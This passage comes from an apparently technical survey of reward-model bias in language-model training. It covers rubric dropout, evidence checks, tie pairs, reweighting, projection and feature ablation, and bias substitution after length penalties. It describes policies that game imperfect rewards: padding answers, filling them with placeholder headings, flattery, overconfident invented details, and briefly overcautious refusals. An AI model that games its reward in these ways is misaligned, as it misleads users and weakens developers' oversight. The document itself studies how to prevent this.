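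Dropping criteria at random does not change, on average, which answers the training favours. If the full rubric gives an answer an advantage $u$ over the others (before scaling), and each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, the expected advantage is $(1-f)u$. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially when the advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method works.

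They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers on other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The best scores during training differed much less (31.2% and 31.5% on medical questions), so a developer who knew when to stop would gain little from dropout. Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak, which on science questions was 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it.

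Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, and all come from one family of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored answers with rubrics, so its scores show that the policy met more criteria but not that its answers were better overall. Dropping criteria also cannot add one that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, as a complement to dropout. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) proposes comparing answers separately on each dimension of quality, because the total score can hide an imbalance between dimensions.

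### Credit tied to evidence in the answer

Neither grouping nor dropout helps much if the checker credits an answer for things it doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the checker credited an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

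To measure how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When they deleted only generic statements, the models still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The credit therefore depended on the required content far less than it should have.

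MetaRubric has the checker give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports the claim. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer that only mentions regional differences should score near zero for content, however well it seems to satisfy the criterion. The reward also falls if the answer as a whole is padded or off-topic. The method also revises unclear criteria during training and checks whether a small model can answer factual questions from the policy's answer alone.

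With Qwen3-4B, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 72.4% to 78.4% compared with standard training on a fixed rubric. On the hard part of HealthBench, the accuracy score rose from 10.56 to 13.02, but a different training algorithm with no evidence checks reached 13.28. Removing only the evidence checks from MetaRubric, which gives the best estimate of what they contribute, lowered the HealthBench score by 1.22 points and a dental imaging score by 2.59.

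Each result comes from one training run, so some of these differences could be chance. The main experiments do not repeat the deletion test with the three-part score. The same checker gives all three scores, so if it overlooks missing content when judging satisfaction, it may also do so when judging whether the content is present.

### The surface features that rubrics discourage and encourage

A rubric probably discourages features that don't help an answer meet any criterion, such as flattery or a confident tone. The evidence is indirect, since these studies measured length, errors and relevance but not tone. The benefit also depends on the checker. Fan and Yoon found that empty assurances and generic safety advice could earn credit for missing content.

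Rubrics encourage length, because a longer answer is more likely to contain what the criteria require. They also encourage disclaimers, although the ordinary reward models tested by Fein and colleagues tended to penalise hedging. Some rubrics reward formatting directly. Yang and colleagues reproduce one for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of anatomical factors, as well as a brief answer. Late in Yang and colleagues' training without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

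A developer can look for such incentives before training by editing answers and rescoring them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing the answer changed the score by about as much as deleting the advice.

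The results differed in other fields. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, naming an item did not raise the score, but adding correct, unrequested material raised it by 10.8 points. Well-written criteria can therefore stop a policy from gaining points by merely naming items, but still reward it for writing too much. Creative and practical writing was an exception, where answers became more appropriate after training on the weighted sum, though the researchers do not know why.

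## Correcting the reward model

A developer who has found a bias can correct it in the training pairs, the training procedure or the finished model's scores. The first two require a new training run. Correcting the scores takes much less compute, but it can only remove the effect of a feature the model already represents. It cannot make the model detect errors it misses.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

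Bharadwaj and colleagues searched their reward models' training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. A sentence about healthy blood pressure, for example, might become one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The verdict stayed the same, so the plain answer was preferred to the one with jargon. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

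The developer has to name the feature in advance and pay for the rewriting, but doesn't need new verdicts, because adding jargon to a rejected answer is unlikely to make it the better one. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of counterfactual pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

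After the correction, disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not previously favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, but the answer with the feature loses in every added pair, so training lowers that answer's score whether or not it was too high.

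### Adding pairs that should tie

Ties avoid this problem, because they discourage a preference in either direction. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of the two tied answers, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 if either answer leads by 1 point and to 1.55 if either leads by 3.

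In Moya and colleagues' simulation with five items, the comparisons determined only the sum of the weights on a useful feature and a spurious one. A spurious weight of zero best fits a tie between items that differ only in the spurious feature, so the useful feature gets the whole sum.

Ties also help when the reward model reads quality badly. In the earlier worked example with a perfect judge, suppose the developer adds $\tau$ ties for every ordinary pair, and that the tied answers differ only in length, by as much as ordinary answers do. The best weight on length becomes

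$$w_L = \frac{rs}{(1+\tau)(1+s)-r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, adding one tie per ordinary pair lowers the length weight from 0.217 to 0.104, and adding nine lowers it to 0.020. The weight on the quality reading rises slightly. The average squared error on ordinary pairs also rises, from 0.46 towards 0.50, because length was useful evidence there, but a policy now gains little by padding its answers.

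*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for their linear setting. Ties that differ only in spurious features make the model less vulnerable to those features without impairing what it learns about the causal ones. Constructing such ties automatically and choosing which features to target are still open problems.

The developer can create some ties without asking the experts, by pairing an answer with a copy stripped of its Markdown and labeling the two equal. That label is wrong if the experts would have preferred the formatted version, as they might for a long set of instructions, so they should first judge a sample of these pairs.

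### Building pairs without naming the surface features

Both methods so far need a list of surface features. Crome, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), starts from a list of good qualities instead. A large language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an answer to raise or lower one of them. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair, in which the better version is labeled the winner. Crome then makes neutral pairs by placing pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labeling them as ties. The example below is invented.

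| Kind of pair | Question | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Ask your doctor first, because together they raise the risk of bleeding. | Ask your doctor first. | A wins |
| Neutral | How do I repot a fern? | The same as above | The same as above | Tie |

The causal pair trains the reward model to prefer answers that give the reason, but answer A is also longer, so the pair could also train it to prefer length. The neutral pair counteracts this because A's extra words don't help someone repotting a fern.

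Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the pairs and trained with the tie loss above (their paper prints it with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake). The accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma 2 9B rose from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench. Much of the gain was on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 83.5% overall and did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions.

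The method also worked when a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the pairs. The accuracy of a reward model that compares two answers directly rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the transformed inputs of reWordBench. Every version of Crome that included ties did better than one with only causal pairs.

The developer pays for many rewrites and a training run, and has to trust the language model to identify what makes an answer good. If that model lists an engaging tone as a quality, the causal pairs will teach the reward model to reward it. A reward model could also satisfy the neutral pairs by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, while still favouring longer answers among those on topic. The gain on reWordBench suggests that Crome teaches more than this, although paraphrases and stray punctuation don't directly test a preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that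 their method recovers the true causes of quality, but the proof assumes that changing a quality doesn't change the surface features, which is not true of the warfarin pair.

### Giving some verdicts more weight

A developer can also keep the original preference pairs and change the weight of each one. Wang and colleagues calculated these weights for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the data. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.

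The researchers call the measure of this effect a susceptibility. For benchmark split $i$ and training pair $j$, it is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, $L$ is the average loss over all pairs, and the covariance runs over the altered models. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split. The developer states the desired changes in the benchmark losses as a list $d\mu$, and the weight of each pair is then

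$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j.$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. It gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that reweighting. The researchers targeted a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, then trained a new reward model with the resulting weights. They also tried a finer target, with separate goals for five kinds of question.

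| Accuracy | Original weights | Three goals | Separate goals by kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three goals, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, hardly changed. The new model therefore relied less on style but was no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

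These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers took both the goals and the test from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a B200, a high-end Nvidia chip. A developer can reuse the weights within a model family. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

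A drawback when verdicts are expensive is that the method reverses some of them. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs with negative weights, which made up 5.3% of the pairs with the three goals and 18.1%, or about 13,500 pairs, with the finer ones. If experts had supplied the verdicts, the reward model would have learned the opposite of thousands of their judgements, many of them presumably correct.

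### Separating quality from surface features during training

ODIN, an early method of this kind, has the reward model score quality and length separately so that the developer can leave out the length score, but the developer has to know beforehand that length is the problem.

CausalRM tries to avoid this requirement. Yang and colleagues, whose causal graph appeared earlier, designed it to divide the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into two sets of numbers, one for causal and one for non-causal factors. Training then does four things:

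- It predicts the verdict from the causal set alone.
- It limits how much information the causal set can hold.
- It trains a second predictor to guess the verdict from the non-causal set, while adjusting the representation so that this predictor fails.
- It requires the two sets together to reproduce the original representation, so that neither can be left empty.

To test the method, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in a set of conversations and to 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one answer in a training pair had the prefix, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test set, 30% of answers had the prefix, regardless of quality. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training on the unaltered data. It fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that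 also limits the information but has no non-causal set, so the limit alone may account for much of the protection.

Policies trained with CausalRM also did better. On two sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 66.9% before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with a standard reward model, and 74.0% after training with CausalRM. On the harder set, training with the standard reward model lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 50.1%, while training with CausalRM raised it to 56.1%.

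The design does not guarantee that surface features stay out of the score. The second predictor helps remove anything that predicts the verdict from the non-causal set, but nothing directly removes length from the causal set. If length helps predict verdicts, training favors keeping it there. The prefix test is also easy, because a fixed phrase is simpler to isolate than real agreement with a user's opinion. The developer must also tune four extra settings.

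Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a different signal. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. The reconstruction error, $s$, should be small for an answer that addresses the prompt and larger for one padded with general remarks. The reward model then trains on

$$-\ln\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

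where $r$ is its score, the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ sets the strength. To fit the same verdicts despite the added term, the reward model has to learn its usual score minus $ks$, so it marks down answers that stray from the prompt. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, since a wrong answer can be on topic. Lu and colleagues also had to turn the signal off for pairs in which the chosen answer looked much less relevant than the rejected one, because a proper refusal of a dangerous request can seem off-topic. Flattery that refers to the user's question would probably escape the penalty.

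### Why averaging several reward models is not enough

A developer might train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their errors cancel. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance $V_e$ and an independent part with variance $V_\varepsilon$. With $M$ models, the variance of the average's error is

$$V_e + \frac{V_\varepsilon}{M}.$$

If $V_e = 0.25$ and $V_\varepsilon = 1$, the variance falls from 1.25 with one model to 0.45 with five and 0.26 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.25, and a policy trained on the average can still exploit the error that the models share.

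Reward models trained on the same verdicts share many errors, and averaging the models does not remove them. In the worked example with a perfect judge, every reward model has a length weight of about 0.217, and so does their average. Averaging reduces only the chance variation around that value.

Averaging reward models from different developers can partly cancel their biases, because the models may be biased in opposite directions. The five models that Fein and colleagues tested had opposite biases on verbosity. But all five penalised hedging, so their average would almost certainly penalise it too. Eisenstein and colleagues state this limit in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

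### Subtracting the effect of length from the scores

Length calibration corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. The developer scores many answers, estimates how the score varies with length, and subtracts the estimated effect of length from each score. Huang and colleagues developed a version of this in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025). It requires no labels and takes almost no compute.

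However, the estimate includes the legitimate link between length and quality. In the worked example, the reward model's weight on length itself is 0.217, but its scores rise by 0.400 on average for each unit of length. Subtracting 0.400 leaves a weight of −0.183 on length. When two answers are equally good, the calibrated model therefore penalises the longer one almost as much as the original model rewarded it.

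Pooling answers to different prompts can make calibration even worse. In the earlier example of four answers to two questions, scores rose with length overall, but the shorter answer to each question scored 0.5 points higher. The overall slope is 0.0054 points per word, so calibration subtracts an extra 0.27 points from an answer that is 50 words longer and widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.77 points. Fein and colleagues make the general point that a correction based on pooled scores may not improve the choice between answers to one prompt.

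### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal state. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, from which its final layer computes the score. To find the direction that represents verbosity, they take the average state for verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a probe, $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove the part of each answer's state that lies along the probe:

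$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mathbf{p}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}_k.$$

The sum can include several probes, once they have been made perpendicular to one another. The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the component completely.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, verbosity and correctness, and the final layer adds half the verbosity to the correctness. A verbose answer with state (3, 2) scores 3.5, and a concise answer with state (1, 2) scores 2.5. Projecting out verbosity turns both states into (0, 2), so both answers score 2.

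The table gives averages over the five reward models. The correlations are averages of their absolute values within prompts.

| Measure | Before | After the length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Correlation of score and length, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of score and length, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the best of 64 answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.8% |

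The researchers accept a loss of up to 5 points on RewardBench 2, a generous margin because it is about the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard. The actual loss was 0.8 points. A similar correction for hedging left average accuracy at 70.1%.

The method needs a named feature and a few hundred prompts with contrasting answers, but no retraining. The examples should resemble the answers that the reward model will score. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built a new probe from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one built from mathematics solutions.

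The projection failed to correct the reward models' preference for agreement with the user. It could not reduce the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing the reward for agreeing with right ones, or causing other damage. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful information. In the two-number example, this would be like using one number for both verbosity and correctness.

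### Switching off individual features

A sparse autoencoder allows finer edits to the internal state. This separate network rewrites the state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then converts the list back. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of bold markers.

SteerRM, Sun and colleagues' method, starts with 500 pairs of answers that differ only in Markdown. It looks for features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently, selects the top ten, and sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. Most of the strongest candidates were in the second to fourth layers of the network, where models tend to process the surface of a text.

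Over six reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. The researchers also tried skipping the autoencoder and subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain states directly. The results for Skywork-Reward show why a developer should never judge a correction by Hard accuracy alone:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
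|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
| SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Direct subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | 52.1% |

Direct subtraction gave by far the best Hard accuracy, but only because the reward model now strongly favored plain, short answers. It could barely distinguish good answers from bad ones when their styles matched.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, but their test does not support so broad a claim. They subtracted the same vector from every answer's activations in several layers, even when the answer had no Markdown. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only the component of each answer's last-layer activation that lies along the probe. It reduced accuracy only slightly and needed no autoencoder.

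SteerRM requires no training, but it needs an existing autoencoder for the reward model's underlying language model, and running the autoencoder adds some computation to every score. The features also have to be chosen separately for each reward model. Applying the features chosen for Skywork-Reward to Tulu 3 raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and the average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

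### Overcorrection

Direct subtraction is an extreme case of overcorrection, which removes useful information along with the bias or reverses the bias. Fein and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) observed that corrections for length often do this and hurt later performance. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, the paper by Bu and colleagues, presents a method that varies the weight of length with the context instead of suppressing it everywhere.

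In the reweighting experiment, accuracy fell on some prompts that need long answers. RM-Bench includes questions that touch on safety but deserve a full answer. The good response to these is usually much longer than the bad one, which is often a short refusal. When Wang and colleagues trained with the three goals, Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the verdict in 27% of them, presumably because they looked like evidence for a length bias. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain in Hard accuracy. The finer goals kept the fall to 1.7 points without this repair, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score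 more.

The right strength of correction also differs between models. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favoured statements of high confidence for questions they could answer correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to about zero for both models.

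A developer should therefore train the reward model to favor a surface feature as often as experts do, rather than to ignore it. If experts choose the structured answer in 80% of counterfactual pairs, a reward model that chooses it in 50% has a new bias against structure. It also helps to set aside some prompts that need long answers, and to stop strengthening the correction when accuracy on them starts to fall.

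### Choosing a correction

For a simple bias that the developer can name, such as length or hedging, projection is a sensible first choice because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. The developer can try several strengths in an afternoon and compare each with expert verdicts. If the reward model needs retraining anyway, ties are the better choice, especially for formatting, where a script can produce them.

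A known bias that is entangled with quality, such as agreement with the user, is much harder to correct. Projection failed to remove it, and training on pairs in which the agreeable answer always lost made the models' choices less like people's. A more promising approach would be to ask the same question twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one, and have the correct answer win both times. This would separate agreement from correctness. Such pairs need reliable verdicts, so they are a good use of expert time, but the experiments above did not test them.

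If the bias is unknown, the developer needs a method that doesn't require a list of biases, such as Crome's causal and neutral pairs or CausalRM's separated representations. Neither method identifies the bias it removes, so the developer still has to read the policy's answers. Once someone notices the goblins, the developer can treat them as a known, simple bias.

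## Testing whether the bias has gone or moved

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. RM-Bench, counterfactual pairs and correlations between score and length all work this way. But the policy generates new answers during training, and a correction that removes a bias on the audit set can push the policy towards another surface feature without improving its answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. To detect it, a developer has to examine the answers the policy generates after optimisation against the corrected reward model.

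### How training enlarges a small bias

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy trains too long on an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels, then optimised against its score using reinforcement learning or best-of-N. In what they called overoptimization, the gold score rose at first but then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

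Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero when both policies give every answer the same probability. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.7$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = 7.4$. Whatever the constants, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

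The labels in this experiment contained no bias, since the same gold model supplied them and defined quality. Quality declined because the proxy did not reproduce the gold model on every answer. Perfect expert verdicts would therefore not protect a developer from overoptimization. It is also unclear how much more verdicts would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the number of labels but did not find a clean law for its effect.

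An audit set measures how a reward model scores ordinary answers, but training favours the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Once a policy can no longer improve its answers, it can raise its score only by writing answers that the reward model overrates.

Lamparth and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution. If training finds the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the start, the average features change by

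$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,w,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features in the starting policy's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If length has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.05, and is unrelated to the other features, training lengthens the average answer by 0.05 standard deviations at $\beta = 1$, but by a full standard deviation at $\beta = 0.05$. The audit set shows the same small weight in both cases.

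### A length correction that raises confidence

The covariance matrix matters because surface features are rarely independent. Suppose that length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers, and that their covariance is −0.5 because longer answers leave more room for hedging. The reward model has a weight of 0.4 on length and 0.3 on confidence, and the penalty strength is 1. The developer then removes the weight on length.

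| Reward model | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.25 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.10 |
| Length weight set to zero | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | +0.30 |

The correction triples the rise in confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays at 0.3. It removes the reward for length, which had been limiting that rise because longer answers contained more hedging. It also makes the answers shorter than they were before training.

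The correction also reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.36 to 0.30, which slightly weakens the effect of training. If the developer rescaled the corrected scores to the original spread, confidence would rise by 0.36.

Researchers had seen signs of this problem in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse.

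### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the corrected reward model. They classify the correction by the change in true quality and by whether any surface feature other than the target changes.

| True quality | No other surface feature changes | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
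| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

When a correction improves the answers but also introduces a new bias, the improvement makes the bias easy to miss. The new bias may then remain until someone notices and corrects it, perhaps creating another.

The definition counts any change in another surface feature, including a decrease. If a length correction also made the policy less overconfident, but quality stayed the same, the result would be classed as bias substitution in the table. A developer should therefore check the direction of each change as well as the label.

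The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to build the correction. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward model's score depends on length and on its square, so the slope differs between short and long answers. They estimated the weight on length as 1.0 from an audit set of answers of average length, and as −1.4 from a set whose answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate caused harmful substitution, while subtracting the second produced a contaminated success.

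### What an audit set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on an audit set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. They do this by constructing four starting policies that lead to these four outcomes with the same audit set and the same two reward models.

The construction adapts easily to the weights above. The original score is quality plus 0.4 times length plus 0.3 times confidence, and the correction removes the length term. In each starting policy, every feature has a variance of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The last three columns compare the policy trained on the corrected model with the one trained on the original.

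| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.2 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

Any number computed from the audit set, such as accuracy, a win rate or a correlation with length, is the same in all four rows. Adding answers or features to the set wouldn't distinguish the rows, and neither would knowing the true quality of every answer in it, because the rows differ only in how features occur together in the policy's own answers.

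The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. A developer who samples the audit set from the starting policy and knows the penalty strength $\beta$ can estimate the outcome of training without running it, by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the starting policy almost never gives.

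Audit scores are informative but incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's result was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found a strong link between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, but according to Lamparth and colleagues, they tested only four reward models.

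Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if the penalty for drifting from the original model had doubled. A developer who checks only accuracy could mistake the effect of weaker training for the effect of removing a bias.

A second theorem shows that the developer can identify the outcome by measuring how true quality and every listed surface feature change between the two trained policies. This is almost true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the same changes, but the theorem is still useful as a list of what to measure. However, it assumes a complete list of the surface features that matter and a measure of true quality, which developers of reward models usually lack.

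### A length penalty in a real training run

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four times at each setting, for 600 steps per run, changing only the random seed.

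They then tested the policies on general prompts and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers, and the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was correct. MMLU is multiple choice.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
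| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped after a user's objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strong penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so stated confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

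Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already penalise. This reward model penalised hedging in Fein and colleagues' tests.

The evidence that the bias moved to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it gave more wrong answers with about the same confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and they did not measure how often the policies refused to answer.

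Other biases in the same reward model could have contributed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who changed answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a strong language model. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that the language model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. A policy that learned to invent details would probably also get more questions wrong.

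The size of the penalty also matters. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to correct. The weaker penalty brought the average back to 188 tokens, close to its starting value of 192, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. The clear damage appeared when the penalty made answers shorter than they were before training. A correction that only cancels the bias may therefore be much safer than this experiment first suggests.

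The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models, using a different reward model. Even with the penalty, GPT-4's preference for the trained policy declined late in training. They identified the remaining problem as overcautious refusals, but Lamparth and colleagues note that this finding was qualitative and did not include a comparison with the unpenalised policy.

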